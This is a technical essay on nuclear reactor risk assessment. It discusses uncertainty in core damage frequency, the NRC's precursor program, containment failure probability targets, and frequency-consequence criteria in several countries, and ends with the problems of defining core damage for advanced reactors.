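Standard software can handle only parameter uncertainty automatically, so published ranges cover little else. In studies from the 1980s, the 95th percentile for CDF was typically at least ten times the 5th. Analysts cannot assign a distribution to accidents that no one has imagined, and to include model uncertainty they would have to assign probabilities to rival models. NUREG-1150 avoided assigning those probabilities for earthquakes by reporting separate results for two sets of hazard curves, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from EPRI.

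The comparison of Japanese and American reactors suggests how large model uncertainty can be. The plants are similar in design, but the American mean CDF is seven to nine times the Japanese one. Narukawa and colleagues found that Japanese analysts use lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases by about a factor of ten. Equipment added after Fukushima also lowers the Japanese CDFs, but an earlier study estimated that one major addition, a separate backup facility, lowered CDF by only a factor of two. Narukawa and colleagues did not rerun any model with the other country's data, so they can't say how much each cause contributes. They conclude that the low values reflect data and modeling choices and are not direct measures of safety. Their finding that many Japanese reactors now have higher reported CDFs than in 2004, despite the added equipment, supports this conclusion.

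Early assessments were incomplete in their treatment of fires, which analysts later corrected. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned cables that served many safety systems. WASH-1400, published that year, included only a cursory analysis of the fire, and detailed fire models followed in the next few years. In the NRC's two-reactor study, fires account for 40 percent of the CDF of one reactor at power as it stood in 2012. If an assessment of that reactor had left out fires, its published range would not have accounted for this part of the risk.

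### Precursors

Events that could have led to core damage but did not are much more common than accidents. Coyne (2024), in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*, traces the NRC's program for analyzing them to the review group led by Harold Lewis. The group recommended analyzing these events partly because it was unsure that WASH-1400 had listed all the important accident sequences. The program started in 1979.

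For an event such as a loss of grid power, analysts set the model to match what happened and calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that further failures would have damaged the core. In the hypothetical plant, a loss of grid power leads to core damage with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the event had happened while one of the two diesels was out for repair, the conditional probability would be

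0.02 × 0.2 = 4 × 10⁻³

Some faults lie hidden without any initiating event. For these, analysts multiply the increase in CDF by the time the fault lasted. If one of the plant's diesels had been unable to run for 94 days, the frequency of core damage after grid loss would have risen from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year for that time, so the increase in core damage probability would be

(1.2 × 10⁻⁴ − 6 × 10⁻⁶) × 94/365 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁵

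If the other diesel might have had the same defect, the increase would be about two and a half times as large.

The NRC calls a hidden fault a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least 10⁻⁶. The threshold for initiating events varies by plant. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana with a conditional core damage probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶. It did not count as a precursor because the threshold there is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. A grid loss at South Texas Unit 1 did count, although its probability was lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the number of precursors is only a rough measure of risk.

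Ten events qualified as precursors in 2024, two of them provisionally. Six involved diesel generators or their support equipment. One faulty diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted as two events because it affected both reactors. As with Fukushima, the total depends on whether events with a shared cause are counted separately.

Hunter reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two losses of grid power, each with a conditional probability of at least 10⁻⁴, account for about 65 percent of the total risk from the 74. Precursors with a probability of 10⁻³ or more go into a yearly report to Congress. The NRC states in its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for inclusion that fiscal year.

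Hunter takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that owners and the NRC are managing risk effectively. This is weak evidence for the events that account for most of the risk, since two in ten years are too few to show a moderate trend. Hunter tested nine trends and found only one significant, a decrease at boiling water reactors. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 37 percent.

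Precursors provide better evidence about completeness than a calculated CDF, because the first part of each sequence happened, whether or not anyone had predicted it. The rest of the sequence still comes from a model, so it shares that model's omissions. Coyne reports that all 67 of the NRC's plant models cover high winds and earthquakes, but only 23 cover fires.

Diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the program's highest three-year total. But Idaho National Laboratory, which analyzed records from 93 reactors, found no significant recent trend in how often emergency power systems fail to start. The high total may therefore be due more to chance, or to how long faults went unnoticed, than to generators becoming less reliable.

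## Containment failure probability and the balance between prevention and mitigation

The accident record leaves room for a plant's true CDF to be several times the calculated one. If it is, people nearby depend more heavily on the containment than the plant's owner expects. The conditional containment failure probability (CCFP) expresses how often the containment fails once the core is damaged:

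CCFP = frequency of core damage accidents in which the containment fails ÷ CDF

For the hypothetical plant, containment failures and bypasses have a combined frequency of 2.84 × 10⁻⁶ per year and the CDF is 10⁻⁵, so the CCFP is 0.28. This is an average over very different accidents. The containment fails in 33 percent of the core damage accidents that follow a grid loss, 12 percent of those that follow a small pipe break, and 50 percent of those that follow a tube rupture. Weighting these by each accident's share of the CDF gives the same answer:

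0.6 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.28

### What counts as a failure

Every containment leaks a little, so analysts must decide how severe a leak must be to count as failure. The table applies three definitions of failure to the hypothetical plant. The middle row assumes that half of the late failures cause large releases.

| What counts as a failure | Frequency per year | CCFP |
|---|---|---|
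| Any containment failure or bypass | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 |
| A large release at any time | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.18 |
| A large early release | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.07 |

Only the last figure is below 0.1, the target American regulators chose for new designs. When analysts stop following the accident matters even more. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, the containment failed in 18 percent of cases by the 36-hour cutoff and in 65 percent within a week.

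Reactor vendors also defined containment failure differently. *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues* (Taylor, 1990), a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, compares their definitions. General Electric (GE) and the NRC staff counted a failure when leakage became uncontrollable and much greater than the design allows. Combustion Engineering counted one only if a person more than half a mile away would receive over 25 rem (0.25 Sv).

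Combustion Engineering also averaged only over "credible" accidents, meaning sequences with a frequency above 10⁻⁶ per year. In the hypothetical plant, the tube rupture sequence has a frequency of exactly 10⁻⁶, so this rule would exclude it. The CCFP for large early releases would drop from 0.07 to 0.03, because the excluded sequence contributes two-thirds of the LERF. An analyst could push other sequences below the cutoff by splitting them into narrower ones.

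The company also excluded external events that would both damage the core and break the containment, if they were rarer than 10⁻⁵ per year. This exclusion is harder to defend, because the containment gives no protection in such accidents.

### Why regulators wanted a separate test

A limit on the frequency of releases lets a designer make up for a weak containment with a low CDF. For example, a design with a CDF of 10⁻⁶ per year and a containment that fails in a tenth of accidents has the same release frequency, 10⁻⁷ per year, as a design with a CDF of 10⁻⁷ per year and no containment. If the analysts of both designs missed a cause of core damage with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, the true release frequency is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year for the design with a containment and 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year, about nine times as high, for the one without.

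This is the argument from defense in depth, the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection so that its safety doesn't depend on any single one. Taylor described it as "not putting all the eggs in one basket". He thought the uncertainties were large for accidents with frequencies near 10⁻⁶, because analysts had too little data on common-cause failures, could not easily quantify human error, and might have missed some accidents.

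The argument is good, but it depends on the containment still working in unforeseen accidents. An unforeseen event that cuts off power or shakes the whole site may both damage the core and disable the containment's cooling. A CCFP calculated from known accidents could therefore be too low for unforeseen ones.

An existing plant can have a low CDF but a weak containment. NUREG-1150 estimated Peach Bottom's CDF from internal events at between 4 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, roughly a ninth of Surry's. But the probability of early containment failure after core damage was around one half at Peach Bottom and about 1 percent at Surry, so the estimated frequency of early containment failure was roughly five times as high at Peach Bottom. The NRC had already issued a plan in December 1987 to examine Mark I containments like Peach Bottom's, and it studied improvements such as better hydrogen control and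 alternative water supplies.

Designers of new plants were still sizing containments to hold the steam from a large pipe break. In an NRC transcript, a speaker for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complains that even the advanced designs used criteria from a generation earlier, despite later research on the effects of severe accidents.

### The Commission's decision in 1990

In early 1989 the NRC staff advised the Commission against a separate criterion for containments, but later that year they proposed one in a draft review of the design requirements that EPRI was writing for new reactors. Chilk (1989), the Commission's secretary, noted in *SECY-89-228* that the two positions appeared to be "directly at odds" and said the staff would need the Commission's guidance before a final decision.

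In January 1990 Taylor recommended a CCFP of no more than about 0.1, or a deterministic test that offered comparable protection. A deterministic test checks whether the plant can withstand specified conditions, without estimating how likely they are. His test would require containment stresses to stay within the ASME code's Service Level C limit for at least 24 hours after core damage begins. After that, the containment would still have to prevent an uncontrolled release. Operators could vent it deliberately, use a different cooling system or, given enough time (for example, 48 hours), restore the normal one.

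The staff chose 24 hours so that the radioactivity still in the containment's air, mostly noble gases and iodine, would decay enough for controlled venting to stay within the dose limits in the siting rules. Krypton-88, with a half-life of 2.8 hours, falls to 0.3 percent of its original amount in a day. Iodine-131 loses only about 8 percent, so the delay reduces airborne iodine mainly by giving particles time to settle and sprays time to wash them out.

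The industry was divided. EPRI set no CCFP target because the committee of utilities guiding its work thought a target could distort a design's balance and discourage better core protection. It preferred to limit CDF to below 10⁻⁵ and the frequency of accidents giving more than 25 rem at half a mile to below 10⁻⁶. GE had already committed to a CCFP below 0.1 for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, and Combustion Engineering expected its System 80+ to meet the same target. Westinghouse had made no commitment.

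GE calculated a CCFP of about 0.5 for its reactor without a containment vent and 0.06 with one. The vent has almost no effect on CDF, and the staff expected the reactor to meet the NRC's health objectives by a wide margin either way, so the case for the vent rested largely on the containment target. Part of the improvement in CCFP comes from the definition of containment failure, since a controlled release through a vent does not count as an uncontrollable leak. But the vent is also useful, because it draws gas from above a pool of water that removes many of the radioactive particles, and it can prevent the building from bursting.

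According to *SECY-90-16* (Chilk, 1990), all the commissioners approved a CCFP of 0.1 in June 1990 as a basis for guidance on the new designs, but not as a requirement in itself. They said its use should not discourage accident prevention, and told the staff to consider deterministic alternatives that applicants proposed. They also approved GE's vent, subject to a review of its possible drawbacks.

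In the same memorandum, the Commission rejected the staff's proposed CDF target of 10⁻⁵ for new designs and kept the general goal of 10⁻⁴, because a majority of commissioners did not want to turn the industry's own objectives into new requirements. It also approved a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the frequency of large releases. A plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ and a CCFP of 0.1 has a containment failure frequency of 10⁻⁵, ten times that limit if every failure causes a large release. The rejected CDF target would have given exactly 10⁻⁶. The mismatch may be smaller in practice because some failures release little, but the Commission had not agreed on what "large" meant.

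### The move to a 24-hour test in 1993

Taylor (1992) acknowledged in *The Containment Performance Goal, External Events Sequences* that the staff now had two definitions of containment failure. For the 0.1 target, failure meant an uncontrollable leak much larger than the design allows. For the deterministic test, it meant failing to stay leak-tight for 24 hours or to prevent an uncontrolled release afterwards. The ASME stress limit applied only to metal, so the staff had to find an equivalent for concrete.

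In April 1993 the staff proposed using the 24-hour test for passive designs, which rely more on gravity and natural circulation than on pumps. *2010-10-01 Request for Clarifying Conf Call* (Ward, 2010) reproduces the proposal and its account of the objections. By the time of the proposal, the staff had reviewed GE's reactor and Combustion Engineering's System 80+ and found limits to the CCFP approach. As designers prevent more of the common accidents, the remaining ones are rarer and stranger, and analysts know less about how the containment would perform in them. Nobody was sure, for example, whether water would cool melted fuel on the containment floor, so the staff wanted direct calculations of such cases alongside the probabilities. They still believed that the CCFP target had kept prevention and mitigation in balance.

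In August 1992 the advisory committee wrote that the staff had no adequate technical position on containments for passive designs. It wanted the staff to use the CCFP when writing requirements, instead of passing the target on to applicants, and to specify which threats every containment must withstand. The committee had published its own criteria for this in 1991. EPRI found the proposed 24-hour test broadly consistent with its own requirements and disagreed mainly about which threats the test should include. EPRI had listed 23 threats and failure modes, with design features to deal with them, and the staff considered the list complete.

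The Commission approved the 24-hour test for passive designs in July 1993. The test required the containment to hold for "approximately" 24 hours, and only under the more likely severe accidents. The 1990 version had required a minimum of 24 hours.

A containment can do well on one test and badly on the other. In the slower blackout simulated by Hunter and colleagues, the containment starts to leak 52 hours after the cladding passes 1,200 °C. That is more than twice the required time, although the calculation doesn't show whether its stresses remain within the code's limit. Over a week, however, the conditional containment failure probability in the same study is more than six times the 0.1 target. The requirement to prevent an uncontrolled release after 24 hours narrows the gap between the two tests, but how much depends on how strictly reviewers enforce it and what they assume about repairs.

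### How a safer plant can have a worse ratio

If the owner of the hypothetical plant installs equipment that prevents every core damage accident caused by a small pipe break, the CDF falls by 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year and the frequency of containment failure falls by 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

| | CDF per year | Containment failures per year | CCFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.84 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 |
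| After | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.35 |

Both frequencies are lower, so the plant is safer, but its CCFP is worse. The reason is that the containment copes with pipe breaks better than with the plant's other accidents. If a plant has a core damage frequency F and a CCFP of C, eliminating an accident with frequency f and containment failure probability p gives a new CCFP of

C′ = C + f(C − p) / (F − f)

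The ratio rises whenever p is less than C. Designers usually start by reducing the frequency of the most common accidents, and if the containment handles those well, each reduction will make the CCFP look worse.

By the same arithmetic, a change that makes a plant less safe can lower its CCFP. Adding accidents with a frequency of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, in which the containment fails only 2 percent of the time, would bring the hypothetical plant's CCFP down to 0.1, but its CDF would more than triple and its containment failures would become about 16 percent more frequent. No owner would add such accidents on purpose, but an owner with a CCFP target has less reason to remove them.

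These examples support EPRI's objection to a binding target, but the CCFP is still useful because it reflects improvements that CDF and LERF do not. For example, preventing all of the hypothetical plant's late containment failures would lower its CCFP from 0.28 to 0.07.

### Limiting the ratio, the frequency, or both

The Commission addressed this in 1990 by using the ratio as a guide. If the CCFP rises from 0.28 to 0.35, a reviewer can check whether containment failures have become more frequent or core damage has become rarer. This works only if the reviewer looks at both frequencies and has the authority to accept a plant that misses the target.

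Another solution is to limit the frequency of releases directly, as the NRC (1998) does with its LERF guideline for existing plants. Preventing accidents never raises this frequency, so the limit never penalizes prevention. But it also allows a low CDF to make up for a weak containment, which the defense-in-depth argument was meant to prevent.

Japan sets frequency objectives of 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁶ for large releases, and the survey that Gordon and colleagues summarize also lists one of 10⁻⁵ for containment failure. At those values, one core damage accident in ten leads to containment failure, and one containment failure in ten leads to a large release. The first ratio corresponds to a CCFP of 0.1, but a plant with a low CDF can meet the containment objective with a higher CCFP. The hypothetical plant meets it with a CCFP of 0.28, and would still meet it if the containment failed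 in every core damage accident.

Finland combines a frequency limit with a ratio. New plants must meet the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on large releases, and accidents in which the containment fails early must make only a small contribution to their CDF. For older plants, this rule on early failure has been an objective since 2013. Finland leaves late failures to the frequency limit, so it doesn't need to choose a cutoff time for the ratio.

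The rule on early failure has the same mathematical flaw as the CCFP. In the hypothetical plant, early failures and bypasses account for 7.4 percent of the CDF, and preventing the pipe-break accidents would raise that share to 9.7 percent. The survey gives no number for a "small" contribution, so the Finnish regulator may be able to accept such a change.

The difference between the two countries is clearest for a reactor with a calculated CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and no effective containment. It would meet all three of Japan's frequency objectives and Finland's limit on large releases, but it would fail Finland's rule on early containment failure because every core damage accident would count as an early containment failure.

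## Frequency-consequence curves as an alternative to a single number

CDF and LERF count only accidents past a threshold, and a release just over the threshold for "large" counts as much as one a hundred times bigger. A frequency-consequence curve sets a different permitted frequency for each size of accident. The regulator draws a line on a chart with severity along the bottom and frequency up the side, usually on logarithmic scales. Accidents above the line are too frequent for the harm they would do.

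### Farmer's line

F. R. Farmer proposed the best-known line in 1967, at an international conference on where to build reactors and how to contain them. Britain had put its first nuclear power stations in thinly populated places, and engineers wanted to know whether later ones could stand closer to towns. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, Farmer measured severity by the amount of iodine-131 released, in curies (one curie is 3.7 × 10¹⁰ becquerels), and gave his line a slope of −1.5:

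permitted frequency ∝ release^(−1.5)

A release ten times as large therefore has to be 32 times as rare. The iodine release in the Level 3 example, 10¹⁵ becquerels, is about 27,000 curies. Fukushima released 130 times as much, so an accident of that size would have to be about 1,500 times as rare.

On a line with a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by release is constant, so large and small accidents may contribute equally to the expected release. On Farmer's steeper line, which has a slope of −1.5, the product falls by a factor of 3.2 with each tenfold increase in release. Suppose a reactor has four possible accidents, each ten times the size of the one before, and all exactly on the line. The smallest accounts for 25 percent of the expected release if the slope is −1, and 69 percent if it is −1.5.

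Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, explain why probability times consequence may be a poor measure for rare accidents. One accident in a German study has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per reactor-year and a total dose to the population of 420 million person-rem. The expected dose is only 0.008 person-rem a year, but the dose in any year will be either zero or 420 million, and the standard deviation is more than 200,000 times the mean. Beninson and Lindell report that most writers would give the consequence extra weight at very low probabilities. Their example is a good reason to distrust the average, but how much extra weight to give is a value judgment.

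Farmer's line limits a reactor's releases regardless of its location. To judge a site, analysts must combine the releases with the local weather and population. Farmer suggested a limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. The hypothetical plant would meet this limit, since it is expected to cause 0.002 cancer deaths a year among its 50,000 neighbors. With ten times as many neighbors, it would exceed the limit even without counting deaths farther away.

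Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any one member of the public from a reactor assumed to conform to Farmer's line, and suggested that this risk would be negligible. This helps the case for building reactors near towns, but only with respect to individual risk.

### Many accidents just below the line

Suppose a line allows 10⁻⁴ accidents a year at a certain dose, and a plant has ten accident sequences that would each cause that dose with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. All ten pass individually, but their combined frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, five times what the line seems to allow.

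Okrent (1975), in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, pointed out that integrating along the limit line, as other researchers had done to estimate a reactor's total risk, gives too low a result if many accidents lie just beneath the line. Farmer had expected only a few accidents to come near the line at any reactor. That may often be true, but testing accidents one at a time doesn't ensure it. The result of that test also depends on how finely the analysts divide the accidents, and a modern PSA has many thousands of cut sets to divide.

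One remedy is to lower the line. With ten accident sequences, a line at 10⁻⁵ keeps the total within 10⁻⁴. But a plant with one sequence at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and nine negligible ones would then fail, although its total is acceptable. Beninson and Lindell conclude that in such cases analysts have to add up the contributions anyway.

In 1978, a Canadian working group proposed a rule under which applicants would sum the frequencies of all the accidents in each band of doses and compare the sum with a limit. Applicants also could not claim that a safety system would fail less than once in a thousand demands, even if their analysis predicted a lower failure rate. The group wanted to allow for uncertainty and to make designers consider both prevention and mitigation. Griesmeyer and Okrent found the proposal unclear about human errors and other causes that could disable the ordinary equipment and the safety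 systems together, the failures against which a floor on failure probabilities helps least.

### Cumulative curves

A frequency-number curve, or F-N curve, shows the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Because the curve adds up the frequencies of all such accidents, splitting one accident category into several narrower ones does not change it. WASH-1400 presented its results this way.

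A frequency-consequence curve for the hypothetical plant can be drawn from the table, which lists invented numbers of people killed within weeks by its large early releases. The deaths average 55 per release, which fits the earlier 0.03 probability of early death if about 1,850 people live within a mile. The last column applies the Dutch limit described below.

| Cause of the large early release | Frequency per year | Early deaths | Frequency of at least that many deaths | Dutch limit |
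|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube rupture | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Loss of grid power | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Small pipe break | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 300 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The area under an F-N curve equals the expected number of deaths. Here the curve has three steps:

10 × 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ + 90 × 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ + 200 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per year

Multiplying each frequency by its toll and adding the products gives the same answer. The curve therefore contains the average and shows how much of it comes from the worst accidents.

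Specialists have disagreed about how to read Farmer's line. Okrent read it as a limit on single sequences. Beninson and Lindell thought its early users had left this unclear, and that the only reasonable reading for a reactor with many possible accidents was cumulative. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) classed it as a density, which gives the frequency per unit of consequence. The meaning of the slope depends on the reading, because a density with a slope of −2 corresponds to a cumulative curve with a slope of −1 and so gives large accidents no extra weight. Later British papers also changed Farmer's slope to −1, and Beninson and Lindell draw it that way, so two charts labeled "Farmer's line" may set different limits.

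### The Dutch rule and aversion to large accidents

In the survey that Gordon and colleagues summarize, the Netherlands limits the frequency of accidents that kill n people off the site to

10⁻³ / n² per year

for groups of more than about ten. Dutch practice applies the formula to n or more deaths, so the limit is 10⁻⁵ for 10 deaths and 10⁻⁷ for 100. The hypothetical plant passes at 10 deaths, but exceeds the limit 2.4 times over at 100 and more than five times over at 300. Yet its early-death risk to an average neighbor is only 4 percent of the American health objective. At a site with a tenth as many neighbors, the same releases would kill 1, 10 and 30 people, and the plant would pass easily. Its CDF and LERF are the same at both sites.

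The square gives the Dutch line a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times as rare. The rule in effect treats one accident with 100 deaths as equivalent to a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each, which would kill 1,000 people in total. A regulator who cared only about the number of deaths would choose a slope of −1.

One argument for the steeper slope is that harm can grow faster than the death toll, as when hospitals are overwhelmed or a whole town is lost. The objection is that a person who dies in a small accident loses as much as one who dies in a disaster, so giving extra weight to preventing disasters may save fewer lives for the same money. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe how a British construction research association saw this happening with buildings and bridges, and tried to limit the disproportionate spending.

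They also report that Bowen opposed lower frequency limits for disasters because nobody could easily show that a plant met them. He preferred to keep one limit and demand very high confidence, perhaps 99 percent, that a potentially disastrous plant met it. The Dutch limit for 1,000 deaths, 10⁻⁹ a year, illustrates the problem, because the risk from accidents the analysts overlooked could easily be larger. Bowen's proposal seems more honest where the calculated frequencies are this low, though its only extra protection against the largest accidents is the high confidence it demands.

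One advantage of a steep slope is that it limits the expected number of deaths. For a plant exactly on the Dutch line, accidents with ten or more deaths cause an expected 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths a year, however bad the worst one is. On a line with a slope of −1 from the same starting point, this figure grows with the size of the worst accident, and reaches about 8 × 10⁻⁴ if that accident kills 10,000 people.

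### The British ladder

The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), groups accidents into bands by dose. For the total frequency of accidents in each band at a facility, it sets two values, a basic safety level and a basic safety objective. New facilities should at least meet the level, and ONR will generally not spend its own effort seeking improvements beyond the objective.

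| Dose to a person off the site | Basic safety level, per year | Basic safety objective, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 mSv | 1 | 10⁻² |
| 1 to 10 mSv | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ |
| 10 to 100 mSv | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 to 1,000 mSv | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Over 1,000 mSv | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

The table corrects two apparent misprints in the survey, which gives the doses in sieverts and the fourth objective as 10⁻⁴. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report for a large pressurized water reactor, has the same bands in millisieverts.

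Each step multiplies the dose by ten and divides the frequency by ten, so the slope is −1. Only a separate target reflects extra concern about disasters. It covers accidents that kill 100 or more people, with a level of 10⁻⁵ a year and an objective of 10⁻⁷ a year for the whole site. This target is a single point on an F-N curve, so an accident with 10,000 deaths counts the same as one with 100.

ONR also judges single sequences. For the faults a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, the basic safety level for the off-site dose is 1 mSv if the initiating fault is more frequent than 10⁻³ a year, 10 mSv between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, and 100 mSv below that. The summed bands compensate for the weakness of judging sequences one at a time. Both tests are in ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Under a draft of the next edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles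 for nuclear facilities* (2026), inspectors should look for an overall balance of safety rather than apply each principle rigidly.

The ladder requires work that a CDF does not. A Level 1 assessment counts every sequence that avoids core damage as a success, but some of these still release enough radioactivity to reach the lower bands. EDF and AREVA had to go back through the successful sequences and estimate their releases. They also asked a panel of experts for events missing from the Level 1 model. Two remained after screening: a fuel handling accident in the spent fuel pool and a fuel assembly dropped in the reactor building. Their dose calculation was simple, though. It assumed a child stayed 500 meters downwind for seven days in one standard type of weather, with no protective measures, so it needed no model of the population or an evacuation.

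The Dutch limit for 100 deaths and the British objective are both 10⁻⁷, but the Dutch limit counts only deaths from acute radiation effects, while the British target includes eventual deaths from cancer. If a core damage accident at the hypothetical plant gives each of 50,000 people a 0.004 chance of dying of cancer, it kills 200 of them on average. If every such accident caused at least 100 deaths, the frequency of accidents that large would be 10⁻⁵, which equals the British level and is a hundred times the objective. None of these cancer deaths would count under the Dutch group rule, although they do count under the Dutch limit on individual risk. If each person's chance of dying of cancer is instead 4 × 10⁻⁴, as calculated for the NRC's two-reactor site, the average toll within ten miles falls to 20, and the British result depends on how many deaths the analysts count farther away.

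In the late 1970s, G. H. Kinchin, a British safety official, proposed separate curves for early and delayed deaths. He based the curve for early deaths on the risk from meteorites and allowed delayed deaths to be 30 times as frequent, because he found it hard to justify a smaller difference between dying today and dying in ten years.

### The American method for new designs

Southern Company's *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* describes a project, partly funded by the US Department of Energy, to license reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant. The project's method appears in NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), a draft of the guideline NEI 18-04. The NRC's *RG 1.233* endorses the guideline's first revision as one acceptable method.

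The designer starts with a PSA, groups similar accident sequences into families, and sorts the families by frequency per plant-year, counting all the reactors in the plant together. The frequency-consequence target limits the dose a person at the site boundary would receive in 30 days.

| Event category | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrences | Above 10⁻² | At most 10 mSv, and less for events above 0.1 a year |
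| Design basis events | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | From 10 mSv at 10⁻² to 250 mSv at 10⁻⁴ |
| Beyond design basis events | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | From 250 mSv at 10⁻⁴ to 7,500 mSv at 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The line has a slope of about −1.4 in the middle category and −1.6 in the lowest, close to the slope of Farmer's line. Designers use it to decide which equipment matters most for safety and whether the plant has enough layers of protection. They also recalculate the design basis events assuming that only safety-related equipment works, and the dose must still stay within the NRC's 250 mSv limit.

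Because the target is applied to each family separately, the method adds three tests for the plant as a whole. Doses above 1 mSv at the boundary should occur less than once a year in total, and the plant should meet both of the NRC's health objectives.

These tests would not necessarily catch ten families of 5 × 10⁻⁵ that each give 250 mSv. The dose is far too low to kill anyone within weeks. To break the cancer objective at a risk of 5 percent per sievert, the *average* dose within ten miles would have to be

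2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05) = 0.08 Sv

or about a third of the dose at the boundary, and doses usually fall much faster than that with distance. The plant would probably pass everything. Reviewers would at least notice the crowd, because the method marks a family as risk-significant when its frequency comes within 1 percent of the target and its dose is more than trivial. The guideline also treats the target as an aid for ranking events, not as the boundary of what is acceptable.

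White notes that the method left most of the NRC's other rules in place, so applicants still had to comply with them or ask for exemptions. TerraPower followed the method in its March 2024 application to build Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor, at Kemmerer, Wyoming.

### Curves in everyday decisions

Suppose one plant has a core damage accident that kills 10 people with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, and another has one that kills 1,000 with a frequency of 10⁻⁷. Both plants have 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year. The second looks a hundred times safer by CDF, but under the Dutch rule the first is acceptable and the second is a hundred times over the limit. A regulator who wants to treat rare disasters differently from smaller accidents needs something like a curve.

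Frequency-consequence curves don't always show which of two designs is safer, however. If a design change makes small accidents rarer and large ones more frequent, the old and new curves cross, and someone has to decide which kind of accident matters more. CDF always gives a ranking because it is a single number, but it may not measure the risk that matters for the decision.

The extra work depends on the consequence plotted on the horizontal axis. Plotting releases, as Farmer did, requires only a Level 2 assessment, and plotting the dose at a fixed distance requires a little more. Plotting deaths requires a full Level 3 assessment, whose estimates of early deaths are uncertain enough to move a plant from one end of an F-N curve to the other.

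Once a plant has a Level 3 assessment, routine changes are easier to evaluate than they look. Testing the hypothetical plant's diesels less often would raise the frequency of large early releases after grid loss by 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The estimated death toll from each release would stay the same, so the frequency of 100 or more early deaths would rise from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year. It is harder to keep the death toll estimates up to date as towns grow and evacuation plans change, for every plant whose operator wants to request such a change.

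Contaminated land needs a separate curve. Beninson and Lindell mention the area with fallout above a set level as a possible measure of severity. A curve based on that area would include an accident like Fukushima, which the Dutch group rule does not count. The regulator would first have to set the largest acceptable area at each frequency.

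## Risk measures for reactors in which core damage is hard to define

A frequency-consequence curve based on dose can apply to any reactor because, unlike CDF, it doesn't depend on how the core fails. The American standard's definition of core damage describes a core that loses its water, heats up and oxidizes, but several companies now want to build reactors in which that cannot happen.

### Where the definition breaks down

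In most molten salt reactors, the uranium is part of a hot liquid salt that circulates through the core and a heat exchanger. The fuel is liquid in normal operation, so melting does not indicate an accident. Gases such as xenon bubble out of the salt into a separate system, so some of the radioactivity is already outside the core. A leak from that system could release it while the core runs normally. In its March 2026 replies to comments on a new licensing rule, the NRC accepts that core damage may be impossible to define meaningfully for these reactors.

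Other designs use fuel particles about a millimeter across, each coated with layers of carbon and silicon carbide. The coatings hold in nearly all the fission products up to about 1,600 °C. At higher temperatures, the coatings fail on a few particles at a time. A core can contain billions of particles, so if one in 100,000 has a manufacturing defect, tens of thousands leak from the start of operation. Analysts would have to choose what share of the particles must fail to count as core damage.

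That choice makes a large difference. Suppose a reactor produces 200 megawatts of heat and contains iodine-131 in proportion to its power. If 0.1 percent of the particles fail and lose all their iodine, and nothing else retains it, the release is about 2 × 10¹⁴ becquerels. In the neutral air of the Level 3 example, a person 1 km downwind would receive an inhalation dose of about 0.04 Sv. If 1 percent of the particles fail, the dose is about 0.4 Sv, and there is no natural threshold between the two.

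Coated-particle fuel also makes Level 1 harder to separate from Level 2. Designers of reactors that use it often rely on a "functional containment", a set of barriers that together limit a release, instead of a single strong building. When the coatings are the main barrier, their failure is both fuel damage and containment failure, so a conditional containment failure probability has little meaning.

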